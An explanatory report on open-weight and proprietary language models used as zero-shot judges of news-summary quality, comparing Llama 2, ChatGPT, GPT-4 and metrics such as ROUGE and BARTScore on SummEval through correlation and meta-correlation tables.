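# Open-weight language models as zero-shot judges of text quality: Llama 2, proprietary chat models and agreement with human ratings

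## How a language model judges text, and how its agreement with people is measured

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write, such as those that summarise news articles, translate or tell stories. To find out whether one version of a program writes better than another, developers most trust paying people to read and grade the output. That takes time and money, so since the early 2000s researchers have also used simple automatic metrics, which are fixed formulas or small models that score a text without instructions. In 2023 it became popular to describe the grading task in words to a large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and use the grade in its reply. A language model used this way is called a judge.

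### What a zero-shot judge does

A zero-shot judge works from an instruction alone, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the rating task. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, that the prompt's parts mirror the instructions researchers give to human graders: a description of the task, a definition of the quality being judged, the text with any source it depends on, and the required answer format.

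The procedure for judging text with a language model is simple. In one prompt from the main study of Llama 2 as a judge, *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the model an article and a summary, explain that relevance means selecting the important content of the article, and ask for a one-sentence reason followed by a relevance score from one to five. The number in the model's reply is the grade. Shen and colleagues turned off random variation in the output and cleared the conversation before each new summary, so that no grade could influence the next.

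In direct scoring, researchers ask the model to grade a text on a scale of their choice. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried both a 0-to-100 scale and one to five stars in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* Researchers can also ask which of two texts is better (pairwise comparison), or average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model gives it (the expected score). With any of these methods, they can switch from grading relevance to grading fluency by rewording the prompt, whereas with older metrics they often had to design a new metric.

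### Why researchers want an open judge

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are proprietary chat models, available only through OpenAI's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model themselves.

Cost is a common argument for open judges, but a fairly weak one for small studies. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid an English teacher US$140 to rate 200 stories and less than US$5 for a proprietary model's ratings. Shen and colleagues put the cost of grading 100 summaries with ChatGPT at around US$2. A researcher who has to rent hardware for an open model would save little at that scale. Pairwise comparison raises the cost quickly. Twelve summarisation programs make 66 pairs, and comparing each pair on 100 articles, in both orders, takes 13,200 requests for a single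 quality. Shen and colleagues ran their pairwise test on only 11 of the 66 pairs because they had a limited budget for requests.

Using a proprietary model as a judge requires sending every text to another company's servers. This is harmless for published news but may be against the rules for patient records or students' essays. Researchers can avoid the problem by running a model on their own machine.

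The best argument for using open-weight models as judges is repeatability, since anyone who kept a copy of one from 2023 can still run it. Shen and colleagues used a fixed version of ChatGPT, the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, so that the same model would produce all their grades. When they published, they reported that OpenAI had already taken it down and replaced it. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives its final shutdown date as 13 September 2024. The GPT-4 snapshot from the same study was shut down on 26 March 2026, and text-davinci-003, which Chiang and Lee used for much of their work, on 4 January 2024. Wang and colleagues had no snapshot to name, because they typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website before OpenAI offered programmatic access. Other researchers can reanalyse the grades that Shen and colleagues released, but they can't use the same model to grade a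 new summary. OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-4o snapshots.

### Llama 2

The main open-weight model in the early evidence is Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, available for research and commercial use. They also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because they had not had enough time to test it for unsafe behaviour.

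Each size comes in a base version and a chat-tuned version. Meta trained the base version on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, only to predict the next token. The base version therefore continues whatever text it receives, and it might follow a grading instruction with a grade or with a second instruction. To make the chat-tuned version, Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained the base version further on examples of requests with good replies. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which replies they prefer, a separate model learns to predict those preferences, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the separate model scores highly. Because a zero-shot judge must work from the instruction alone, the chat-tuned version is the obvious one to try.

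On general tests, the largest Llama 2 model seemed roughly comparable to ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT. On school mathematics problems, it scored 56.8% against 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Smaller versions of Llama 2 scored 54.8% and 45.3% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. When the developers used a model to compare Llama 2-Chat's replies with those of its rivals, they chose GPT-4.

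### SummEval

To find out whether a judge agrees with people, researchers need texts that people have already graded. For summaries the usual choice is a dataset from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They picked 100 articles at random from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and took the summaries that 16 programs had produced for each, 1,600 in all. Graders scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

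- Coherence: whether the sentences together form an organised account of a topic.
- Consistency: whether the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed.
- Relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowd workers hired online graded each summary. The two groups' average grades had a correlation close to zero, and later studies generally rely on the experts. In the first round, the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They then reviewed the summaries on which their grades differed by more than two points, with each other's scores in view, and alpha rose to 0.71. The final grades are therefore partly negotiated, which seems reasonable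 for a reference standard but makes human judges look more uniform than three people working alone would be.

The grades also bunch near the top. On consistency, all but three of the programs average above 4.6 out of 5, which leaves a judge little difference to detect. Shen and colleagues used the 12 programs that write new sentences instead of copying them from the article, which gave them 1,200 summaries.

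### ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore

A judge that agrees only moderately with people may still be useful if it outperforms the cheaper alternatives, three of which come up repeatedly.

ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries, usually written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A good paraphrase therefore gets a low score when it shares few words with the reference.

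BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A small language model called BERT turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The metric finds the most similar reference token for each summary token, and the most similar summary token for each reference token. It then averages the similarities in each direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages as the score (*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, 2023).

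Both metrics depend on the reference, and SummEval's references are not very good. Experts gave the references an average of 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

BARTScore can do without a reference. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from the idea that a good summary is one that a text-generating model would be likely to produce from the article. They feed the article $x$ into a model called BART and read off the probability of each successive token $y_t$ of the summary, given the tokens before it. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities over the $m$ tokens, as *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it:

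$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

BART has well under a billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as the smallest Llama 2. The metric takes no grading instruction. Researchers measure different aspects of quality by changing the input text and the text BART has to predict. For example, they can use the reference as input instead of the article, or use the summary as input and the reference as output. Yuan and colleagues also offer variants with extra training. BARTScore-CNN uses a version of BART trained to summarise CNN and Daily Mail stories, the same collection that SummEval draws on. Another variant adds training in paraphrasing. None of the variants is trained on human ratings.

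### Measuring agreement

BARTScore produces negative numbers with no natural scale, so nobody can check whether a given score is correct. Researchers instead measure how closely its scores rise and fall with human ones, and they usually do the same for language-model judges. They report the result as a correlation, which ranges from −1 (the scores move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they move together exactly). Three versions of correlation are in common use.

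Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces each score with its rank, giving tied scores their average rank, and then computes Pearson on the ranks. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of texts. It counts the pairs $C$ that human and judge put in the same order and the pairs $D$ that they put in opposite orders. The variant called tau-b, which Shen and colleagues use, allows for ties:

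$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_h)(N-T_j)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $T_h$ and $T_j$ are the numbers of pairs that the human and the judge leave tied.

Suppose a person and a judge grade the same five texts:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Text E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge grade | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The human ranks are 1 to 5 and the judge's are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4 and 4, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Of the ten pairs, the judge orders six as the human does, reverses none and ties four, so tau-b is 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77. Both figures are much higher than real judges usually reach. Yet the two grades match on only one of the five texts, text D. Removing every text graded below 3 would remove two texts under the human grades but none under the judge's.

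Chance-corrected agreement is a stricter measure, computed as $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters give the same label and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Cohen's kappa estimates $p_e$ from how often each rater uses each label. In the example, the human uses each grade a fifth of the time, so the judge would match by chance 20% of the time. It does match 20% of the time, so kappa is 0. Scott's pi pools the two raters' labels before estimating $p_e$, which lowers the score when the judge uses the grades in different proportions from the human. Here pi is −0.11, although the correlation for the same ten grades is 0.87. Correlation is therefore a reasonable choice for ranking texts or programs, but a poor one when the grades themselves need to be right.

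Researchers also have to decide which texts to correlate. With SummEval there are three possibilities:

- Pooled correlation puts all the summaries into one long list.
- Per-source correlation takes the summaries of one article at a time, computes a correlation within that group, and averages the results over the 100 articles.
- System-level correlation first averages each program's grades over all the articles, and then compares those averages.

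System-level figures tend to be highest, because averaging over 100 articles cancels much of the noise in individual grades. A metric can therefore rank programs fairly well but be nearly useless for picking the better of two summaries. Fabbri and colleagues report a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.53 between ROUGE-1 and the experts' consistency grades. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation per source and found 0.13 for the same metric and quality. Fabbri and colleagues gave ROUGE eleven references per article, which probably explains some of the gap.

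The choice can change which method scores higher. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on SummEval, ChatGPT with the 0-to-100 prompt had an average per-source Spearman correlation of 0.425, compared with 0.379 for the BARTScore variant with both kinds of extra training. When the summaries were pooled, ChatGPT had the lower Spearman correlation, 0.368 to 0.387, but the higher Kendall correlation, 0.306 to 0.291. Ties are a likely reason the two pooled coefficients disagree. A judge that writes round numbers produces many ties, BARTScore produces almost none, and tau-b only lightly penalizes pairs that a judge leaves tied. Small differences between a judge and a metric deserve little weight unless they hold across levels and coefficients.

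### The first results with ChatGPT

Most of the early differences were not small. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in February and March 2023 on five sets of human-graded text. Their per-source Spearman correlations on three of them, averaged over the graded qualities where there was more than one, were as follows:

| Method | SummEval (news summaries) | NewsRoom (news summaries) | OpenMEVA (short stories) |
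|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.014 |
| BERTScore | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| BARTScore | 0.286 | 0.650 | −0.065 |
| BARTScore-CNN | 0.385 | 0.619 | 0.049 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100, no reference | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.507 |

ChatGPT gained most on stories. Many different continuations of a story can be good, so similarity to one reference reveals almost nothing about quality. On NewsRoom, though, BARTScore clearly did best. On a fourth set, RealSumm, ROUGE-1 reached 0.498 and one of the ChatGPT prompts only 0.195. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the people who graded RealSumm counted how many facts from the reference reappeared in each summary, which is close to what ROUGE does. ChatGPT's results also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 0.411 to 0.507 on the stories.

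Chiang and Lee gave language models and three English teachers the same instructions and questions for rating 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. The teachers preferred the human stories on grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance, and so did ChatGPT, by a statistically significant margin. But ChatGPT's scores differed from the teachers'. For example, it gave the human stories 2.44 for likability, while the teachers gave them 3.78. It sometimes answered that an AI cannot feel enjoyment instead of rating likability, so Chiang and Lee repeated the question until they got a number.

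Telling human stories from GPT-2's is an easy test, and agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Chiang and Lee measured this agreement for text-davinci-003, whose ratings had also agreed with the teachers' overall. The Kendall correlation between its ratings and the teachers' ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. Disagreement among the teachers explains some of this weakness, since their grammar ratings correlated only weakly with one another.

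Two other models in the study showed no clear preference for the human stories: text-curie-001, a weaker proprietary model from OpenAI, and T0, an open-weight model trained to follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks. When Chiang and Lee had T0 rate the same story three times, all three ratings matched at most 10% of the time. The failure of text-curie-001 suggests that T0 did badly because it was weak, not because it was open, and most open models in early 2023 were weak. Llama 2, released that July, was a much better candidate, with general test scores close to those of GPT-3.5, but it did badly in its first test against SummEval's experts.

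## Grading news summaries with three sizes of Llama 2

Most of Shen and colleagues' paper examines whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could replace the people who grade summaries. They cover Llama 2 in one paragraph and one table in an appendix, and conclude that the models are "not suitable to be used as zero-shot evaluators". Their figures support this conclusion fairly well for the two smaller models, but for the largest, the support depends on which quality is being graded.

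### The experiment

Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) graded the same 1,200 summaries as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model graded coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in separate requests, for a total of 4,800 grades per model. Shen and colleagues chose their reason-then-score prompt, which asks for a one-sentence reason before the score, because language models often do better on other tasks when they write out some reasoning before the answer. They pooled all 1,200 summaries and correlated each model's grades with the average grade from SummEval's three experts.

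The paper doesn't specify whether its "Llama 2 models" are the base or the chat-tuned versions. The chat-tuned ones seem more likely, because a base model would often fail to reply with a grade, and the 70B model's grades agree with the experts too well for a model that was mostly failing to follow the instruction. If this guess is wrong, the experiment reveals little about the versions that researchers would use as judges. The paper also doesn't report how many replies lacked a usable grade. That could matter for the smallest model, because misread or filled-in grades would pull its correlations towards zero however well it judged the rest.

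### Agreement with the experts

These are the pooled Spearman correlations with the experts' grades. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.001 | 0.114 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.153 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.234 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.234 | 0.357 | 0.155 | 0.248 | 0.25 |
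| ROUGE-1 | 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.323 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.375 | 0.163 | 0.167 | 0.396 | 0.28 |
| BARTScore | 0.381 | 0.271 | 0.168 | 0.381 | 0.30 |
| BARTScore-CNN | 0.461 | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.425 | 0.40 |
| BARTScore-CNN-PARA | 0.455 | 0.413 | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.285 | 0.448 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.427 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.48 |

BARTScore-CNN-PARA is the variant with both kinds of extra training. Shen and colleagues derived the scores for all the simple metrics from the data that Wang and colleagues released.

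Llama 2's agreement with the experts improved with size, but unevenly. The average rose by 0.13 from 7B to 13B, not quite a doubling in size, but by only 0.06 from 13B to 70B, more than a fivefold increase. About three-quarters of that smaller gain came from consistency. Agreement on relevance barely changed, and agreement on fluency fell from 0.187 to 0.155.

The fall in the fluency correlation is probably noise. For 1,200 independent texts, the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√1199, or 0.03. The true error is larger because the summaries are not independent. Each article has 12 of them, and each program wrote 100. A difference of 0.032 is therefore poor evidence that the larger model judges fluency either worse or better.

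The 7B model is close to useless for this task. Its correlations with the experts' rankings for coherence and fluency are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two correlations are significant but tiny. The higher one, 0.114 for consistency, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings. The 13B model does about as well on average as simple word-counting with ROUGE-1.

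### Does the largest model lose to BARTScore?

Shen and colleagues write that even the 70B model "fails to outperform" BARTScore. This is true of their average scores, which are 0.25 for the 70B model and 0.30 for BARTScore. The 70B model is far behind on coherence and relevance, by 0.15 and 0.13, but it trails by only 0.013 on fluency, which is practically a tie.

The claim is wrong on consistency for the plain version of BARTScore, which scored 0.271 while the 70B model scored 0.357. That gap is nearly three times the minimum sampling error. Only the two versions of BARTScore with extra training on news summaries scored higher than the 70B model, at 0.389 and 0.413.

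The 70B model compares even better when agreement is measured by Kendall's tau. Its consistency figure is 0.319, compared with 0.212 for plain BARTScore, 0.305 for BARTScore-CNN and 0.324 for BARTScore-CNN-PARA. Its average over the four qualities is 0.21, only slightly below plain BARTScore's 0.22. These results deserve limited weight, since tau-b only lightly penalises judges that give the same grade to many texts. Still, it seems fair to say that the 70B model is clearly worse than plain BARTScore on two qualities, level on one and better on one.

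The exception, consistency, matters because it covers whether a summary invents or distorts facts, which is often what a developer most wants to check. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs far more hardware than BART, and for news summaries the tuned BARTScore versions beat it on every quality by Spearman correlation.

### ChatGPT and the tuned metrics

ChatGPT's average of 0.39 is well above the 70B model's 0.25, although the two scored similarly on general tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Those tests were evidently poor predictors of how well a model would grade summaries. The gap between the two models is widest on relevance, at 0.20, and narrowest on consistency, at 0.07.

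According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperform the commonly used automatic metrics. That is true of GPT-4, except that both tuned versions of BARTScore have higher Spearman correlations for coherence. It is only partly true of ChatGPT, whose average Spearman correlation is higher than those of ROUGE, BERTScore and plain BARTScore but not that of BARTScore-CNN-PARA, which is 0.41. The order is the same with Pearson correlation but reverses with Kendall's tau, where ChatGPT leads by 0.32 to 0.31. These differences are small enough to treat as a tie. Wang and colleagues had found much the same on all 16 of SummEval's programs.

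Tuning BARTScore takes little compute. Yuan and colleagues downloaded a version of BART already trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. For the paraphrasing variant, they trained it further on 30,000 examples, which took less than an hour on two consumer graphics cards. On SummEval, the summarisation training raises the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.40, and the paraphrase training adds another 0.02.

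However, SummEval probably overstates how well the tuned versions grade summaries. Its summaries come from 12 programs, mostly trained on the same news collection as the tuned versions. One of these programs is itself a BART model, and it has the highest average grade from the experts. BARTScore-CNN measures the probability that a BART model trained on that collection assigns to a summary, so it will tend to give this program high scores, which in this case match the experts' judgment. On NewsRoom, a different set of news summaries, the tuned versions did slightly worse than the plain one in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The tuning is likely to help less with other kinds of text than SummEval suggests.

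Correlations over individual summaries also leave out something that developers care about, which is whether a judge picks the better of two programs. Shen and colleagues tested this separately. For each pair of programs, they gave a point per article to the program whose summary had the higher grade, or half a point each for a tie. They added up the points over the 100 articles and checked whether the judge and the experts preferred the same program. The number of correct choices, averaged over the four qualities, was as follows:

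| Method | Correct out of all 66 pairs | Correct out of the 11 closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 22 | 3.67 |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 | 3.75 |
| BARTScore | 46.25 | 6.50 |
| BARTScore-CNN | 53.25 | 5.75 |
| BARTScore-CNN-PARA | 51.50 | 7.00 |
| ChatGPT | 58.50 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4 | 56.00 | 6.75 |

By this measure ChatGPT does better than the tuned metrics overall, getting 89% of pairs right. Its lead disappears on the 11 pairs of programs that the experts ranked next to each other, where every method except ROUGE-1 gets roughly six or seven right. GPT-4 does no better than ChatGPT on either test, despite its higher correlations.

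There are no such figures for Llama 2. They would be useful because the 70B model could be a mediocre judge of single summaries and still rank programs reasonably well.

### Weaker agreement on better summaries

A pooled correlation depends on both how well a judge recognises which programs are good and how well it recognises which of one program's summaries are good. To measure the second skill alone, Shen and colleagues calculated ChatGPT's correlation with the experts separately on each program's 100 summaries.

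Correlations are much lower within a single program than when all programs are pooled. On consistency, ChatGPT's pooled correlation is 0.423, but its average within-program correlation is only 0.17. Two weak programs probably account for much of the difference. The experts gave them average consistency grades of 3.27 and 3.40, and gave every other program at least 4.25. A judge that gives those two low grades will get a respectable pooled correlation, even if it can't tell the other programs' accurate summaries from their inaccurate ones. The paper doesn't report within-program correlations for Llama 2, but the same two programs may well account for much of the 70B model's best result, a correlation of 0.357 on consistency.

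Shen and colleagues then checked whether the judges' agreement with people depends on how good the summaries are. They call their measure meta-correlation, and it takes three steps. The first is to measure the quality $Q_i$ of each program $i$ as the average of the experts' grades $h_{ij}$ for its $N = 100$ summaries:

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_{ij}$$

The next is to measure the judge's performance $P_i$ on that program, as the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's grades $g_{ij}$ and the experts' grades:

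$$P_i = \rho\big([g_{i1},\dots,g_{iN}],\,[h_{i1},\dots,h_{iN}]\big)$$

The meta-correlation $M$ is the correlation between quality and performance over the $k = 12$ programs:

$$M = \rho\big([Q_1,\dots,Q_k],\,[P_1,\dots,P_k]\big)$$

If a judge follows people equally well whatever the quality of the program, $M$ should be close to zero. A negative value means that agreement gets weaker as the programs get better. Here are six of the 12 programs, with ChatGPT grading consistency:

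| Program | Experts' average grade ($Q$) | ChatGPT's correlation with experts ($P$) |
|---|---|---|
| Improve-abs | 3.27 | 0.404 |
| GPT-2 | 3.40 | 0.528 |
| Bottom-Up | 4.25 | 0.305 |
| Pointer Generator | 4.65 | 0.229 |
| T5 | 4.93 | −0.086 |
| BART | 4.94 | −0.072 |

Over all 12 programs, the meta-correlation is −0.811. On the best programs, ChatGPT's consistency grades have essentially no relation to the experts'.

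These are the Spearman meta-correlations for the main methods. With only 12 programs, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 | −0.524 | −0.042 | 0.238 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.287 | −0.580 | −0.455 | −0.049 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.420 | −0.811 | −0.322 | −0.238 |
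| ROUGE-1 | 0.000 | −0.490 | −0.420 | −0.420 |
| BARTScore | −0.916 | −0.266 | 0.154 | −0.769 |
| BARTScore-CNN-PARA | −0.720 | −0.685 | −0.294 | −0.853 |
| ChatGPT | −0.042 | −0.811 | −0.748 | −0.559 |
| GPT-4 | −0.531 | −0.600 | −0.839 | −0.958 |

Most of the values are negative, and Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges become less reliable as summaries improve. They suspect biases in the neural models, partly because ROUGE has no significant negative values. The ROUGE comparison is not very strong evidence, because ROUGE's agreement with the experts is low to begin with and has less room to fall on the better programs. For the same reason, the 7B model's small meta-correlations don't show that it is a good judge.

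A simpler explanation for consistency is that the experts' grades bunch near the top of the scale. T5's average of 4.93 out of 5 is possible only if at least three-quarters of its summaries received a 5 from all three experts. With so little variation, a few disagreements can push a judge's correlation to zero or below. The significant meta-correlations for all three Llama 2 models are on consistency, though the 7B model's is significant only with Pearson correlation (−0.720). The Llama 2 results may therefore reflect the bunched grades more than the models.

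The ceiling in the experts' grades is a weaker explanation for relevance, where even the best programs average only about 4.3. GPT-4 has its most negative value there, −0.958, probably because of a ceiling in its own grades. It gave summaries by a program called Pegasus an average of 4.96 for relevance, while the experts gave them 4.26. Grades that high leave almost no room to separate good summaries from very good ones, and GPT-4's correlation with the experts on that program was 0.005. GPT-4 also gave all 100 of one program's summaries a 5 for consistency, so no correlation could be calculated.

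Plain BARTScore has no such ceiling, yet its value for coherence is −0.916. Yuan and colleagues reported that BARTScore was more robust than other metrics on high-quality texts from top programs, but these figures are evidence against this for both coherence and relevance. Switching from a language-model judge to a simple metric therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Shen and colleagues suggest a stopgap for people who use these judges anyway. It adds a multiple-choice prompt, in which the model picks one of five descriptions, such as a four for a summary that is mostly relevant. A researcher can grade each program's summaries with both this prompt and the reason-then-score prompt, trust the judge where the two sets of grades agree, and pay for human graders where they don't. Across the 12 programs, agreement between the two prompts predicted how well ChatGPT's reason-then-score grades matched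 the experts' on consistency and fluency, with Spearman correlations of 0.685 and 0.727, but not reliably on coherence or relevance. The experts' grades are also most bunched on consistency and fluency, which could weaken both the agreement between prompts and the agreement with experts. The paper has no results for this method with Llama 2, although running a second prompt on a researcher's own machine would require only more computing time.

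### How far the result generalises

The evidence on Llama 2 comes from summaries of 100 English news articles by 12 programs. The programs all date from 2017 to 2019, according to Fabbri and colleagues, and the experts' overall averages for them range from 3.09 to 4.57. Some of the programs' summaries contain repeated words and garbled references that current models rarely produce. If agreement does weaken as summaries improve, the 70B model would probably do worse on summaries from a current model than its average of 0.25 suggests. The experiment can't test this because SummEval has no summaries from current models.

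The result also may not carry over to other open models. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 with human grades for accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with similar figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, a later open-weight model from Meta that is about as small as the smallest Llama 2. These correlations are far above 0.06, but they are probably system-level correlations over a few programs, which tend to run higher than pooled ones. The study's correlations for clarity, 0.67 to 0.8, were not statistically significant, which can happen only with a handful of data points. The figures are encouraging about Llama 3 8B, but they don't show how it would have done on the test that Llama 2 failed.

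The prompt is another reason for caution, because Shen and colleagues designed it around ChatGPT. To define each quality, they took the first sentence of SummEval's definition, asked ChatGPT to define the same term, and added phrases from its answer. They thought a model might grade better with definitions partly in its own words. They also tried other prompts, but report those results only for ChatGPT. One pair of prompts used SummEval's full definitions with nothing added, and another prompt came from Wang and colleagues. The pooled Spearman correlations were:

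| ChatGPT prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-then-score | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.285 | 0.448 | 0.39 |
| Reason-then-score, SummEval definitions | 0.339 | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.440 | 0.37 |
| Multiple choice | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.384 | 0.37 |
| Multiple choice, SummEval definitions | 0.430 | 0.327 | 0.258 | 0.240 | 0.31 |
| One to five stars | 0.418 | 0.297 | 0.246 | 0.393 | 0.34 |

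ChatGPT's own phrases added only 0.02 to its average with the reason-then-score prompt, so the tailored definitions probably explain little of its lead over Llama 2. The choice of prompt as a whole matters more, since it moves ChatGPT's average between 0.31 and 0.39. On consistency, the 70B model scored 0.357, higher than ChatGPT did with three of the five prompts.

Even so, ChatGPT's lowest average is higher than the 70B model's only average. If Llama 2 is about as sensitive to prompts as ChatGPT, a better prompt might raise the 70B model to the level of plain BARTScore, but it would be unlikely to match ChatGPT's best average. Llama 2 could also be more sensitive than ChatGPT, and Shen and colleagues did not look for a prompt that suited it. They also took every grade from the model's written reply, although researchers can obtain scores in other ways from a model that runs on their own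 machine.

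## Same model, different way of asking

A researcher who runs an open-weight model can read the probability it gives to every next token, as well as the text it writes, and so can keep the weights fixed and change only how the judgement is obtained. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) reports the most useful experiment of this kind for Llama 2. It tested Llama 2-Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with FlanT5, a family of open models that Google trained to follow instructions on many language tasks. The 13B Llama model's average correlation with SummEval's experts ranged from 0.07 to 0.39, depending on how its judgement was obtained.

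### From a written grade to a ranking

For direct scoring, Liusie and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 in a short prompt and took the number from the reply.

The expected score starts from a similar request but ignores the written grade. The best-known version is G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Its prompt describes the task in detail and includes a list of evaluation steps that a language model wrote from the definition of the quality. The researcher looks up the probability $p(k)$ that the judge gives to each grade $k$ and takes the weighted average, here on a scale from 1 to 5:

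$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(k)}$$

The denominator corrects for the probability that goes to tokens other than grades. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for two texts:

| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Text B | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.25 |

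Both texts get a written grade of 4, but text B has the higher expected score. Using expected scores also removes the chance involved in drawing each grade at random according to its probability. With random draws, text B gets the higher grade 37% of the time, text A does 17% of the time, and they tie 46% of the time.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can approximate its expected score by averaging the grades from many replies. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did this with 20 ChatGPT replies per text. The method needs random variation between replies, which the temperature setting controls. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, G-Eval's correlation with human ratings fell considerably. At a low temperature, nearly every reply contains the most likely grade, so averaging adds little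 information.

In pairwise comparison, the prompt shows the article and two summaries and asks, for example, which one is more consistent. Liusie and colleagues read the probabilities of the two possible answers, "Summary A" and "Summary B". If text $i$ is Summary A and text $j$ is Summary B, the probability that $i$ is better is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{P(\text{Summary A})}{P(\text{Summary A}) + P(\text{Summary B})}$$

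Text $i$ wins the comparison if $p_{ij}$ is above 0.5. To turn the results into a ranking, they gave each text a win ratio:

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons that text } i \text{ wins}}{\text{number of comparisons that involve text } i}$$

They compared every pair in both orders, which takes $N(N-1)$ comparisons for $N$ texts. An article with 16 summaries needs 240 comparisons, while direct scoring needs 16 grades. Each summary takes part in 30 comparisons, so its win ratio can take 31 different values. But the ratio only ranks the summaries of one article relative to each other, so it doesn't show whether all of them are bad.

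### Results on SummEval

These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' grades, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance:

| Model | Direct scoring | Expected score | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 770M | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FlanT5 3B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5 11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

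ChatGPT's direct scores reached 0.43 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used more detailed prompts. FlanT5 3B matched that score with pairwise comparison, and the 13B Llama model came close.

With direct scoring, the larger Llama model is no better than the smaller one. It is better only with the two finer methods, by 0.08 with expected scores and by 0.12 with pairwise comparison. This pattern doesn't hold for FlanT5, where the 3B model beats the 11B model at pairwise comparison. Neither of the finer methods is always better than the other. For the 13B Llama model, expected scores do better on coherence (0.53 against 0.41) and pairwise comparison does better on fluency (0.31 against 0.17).

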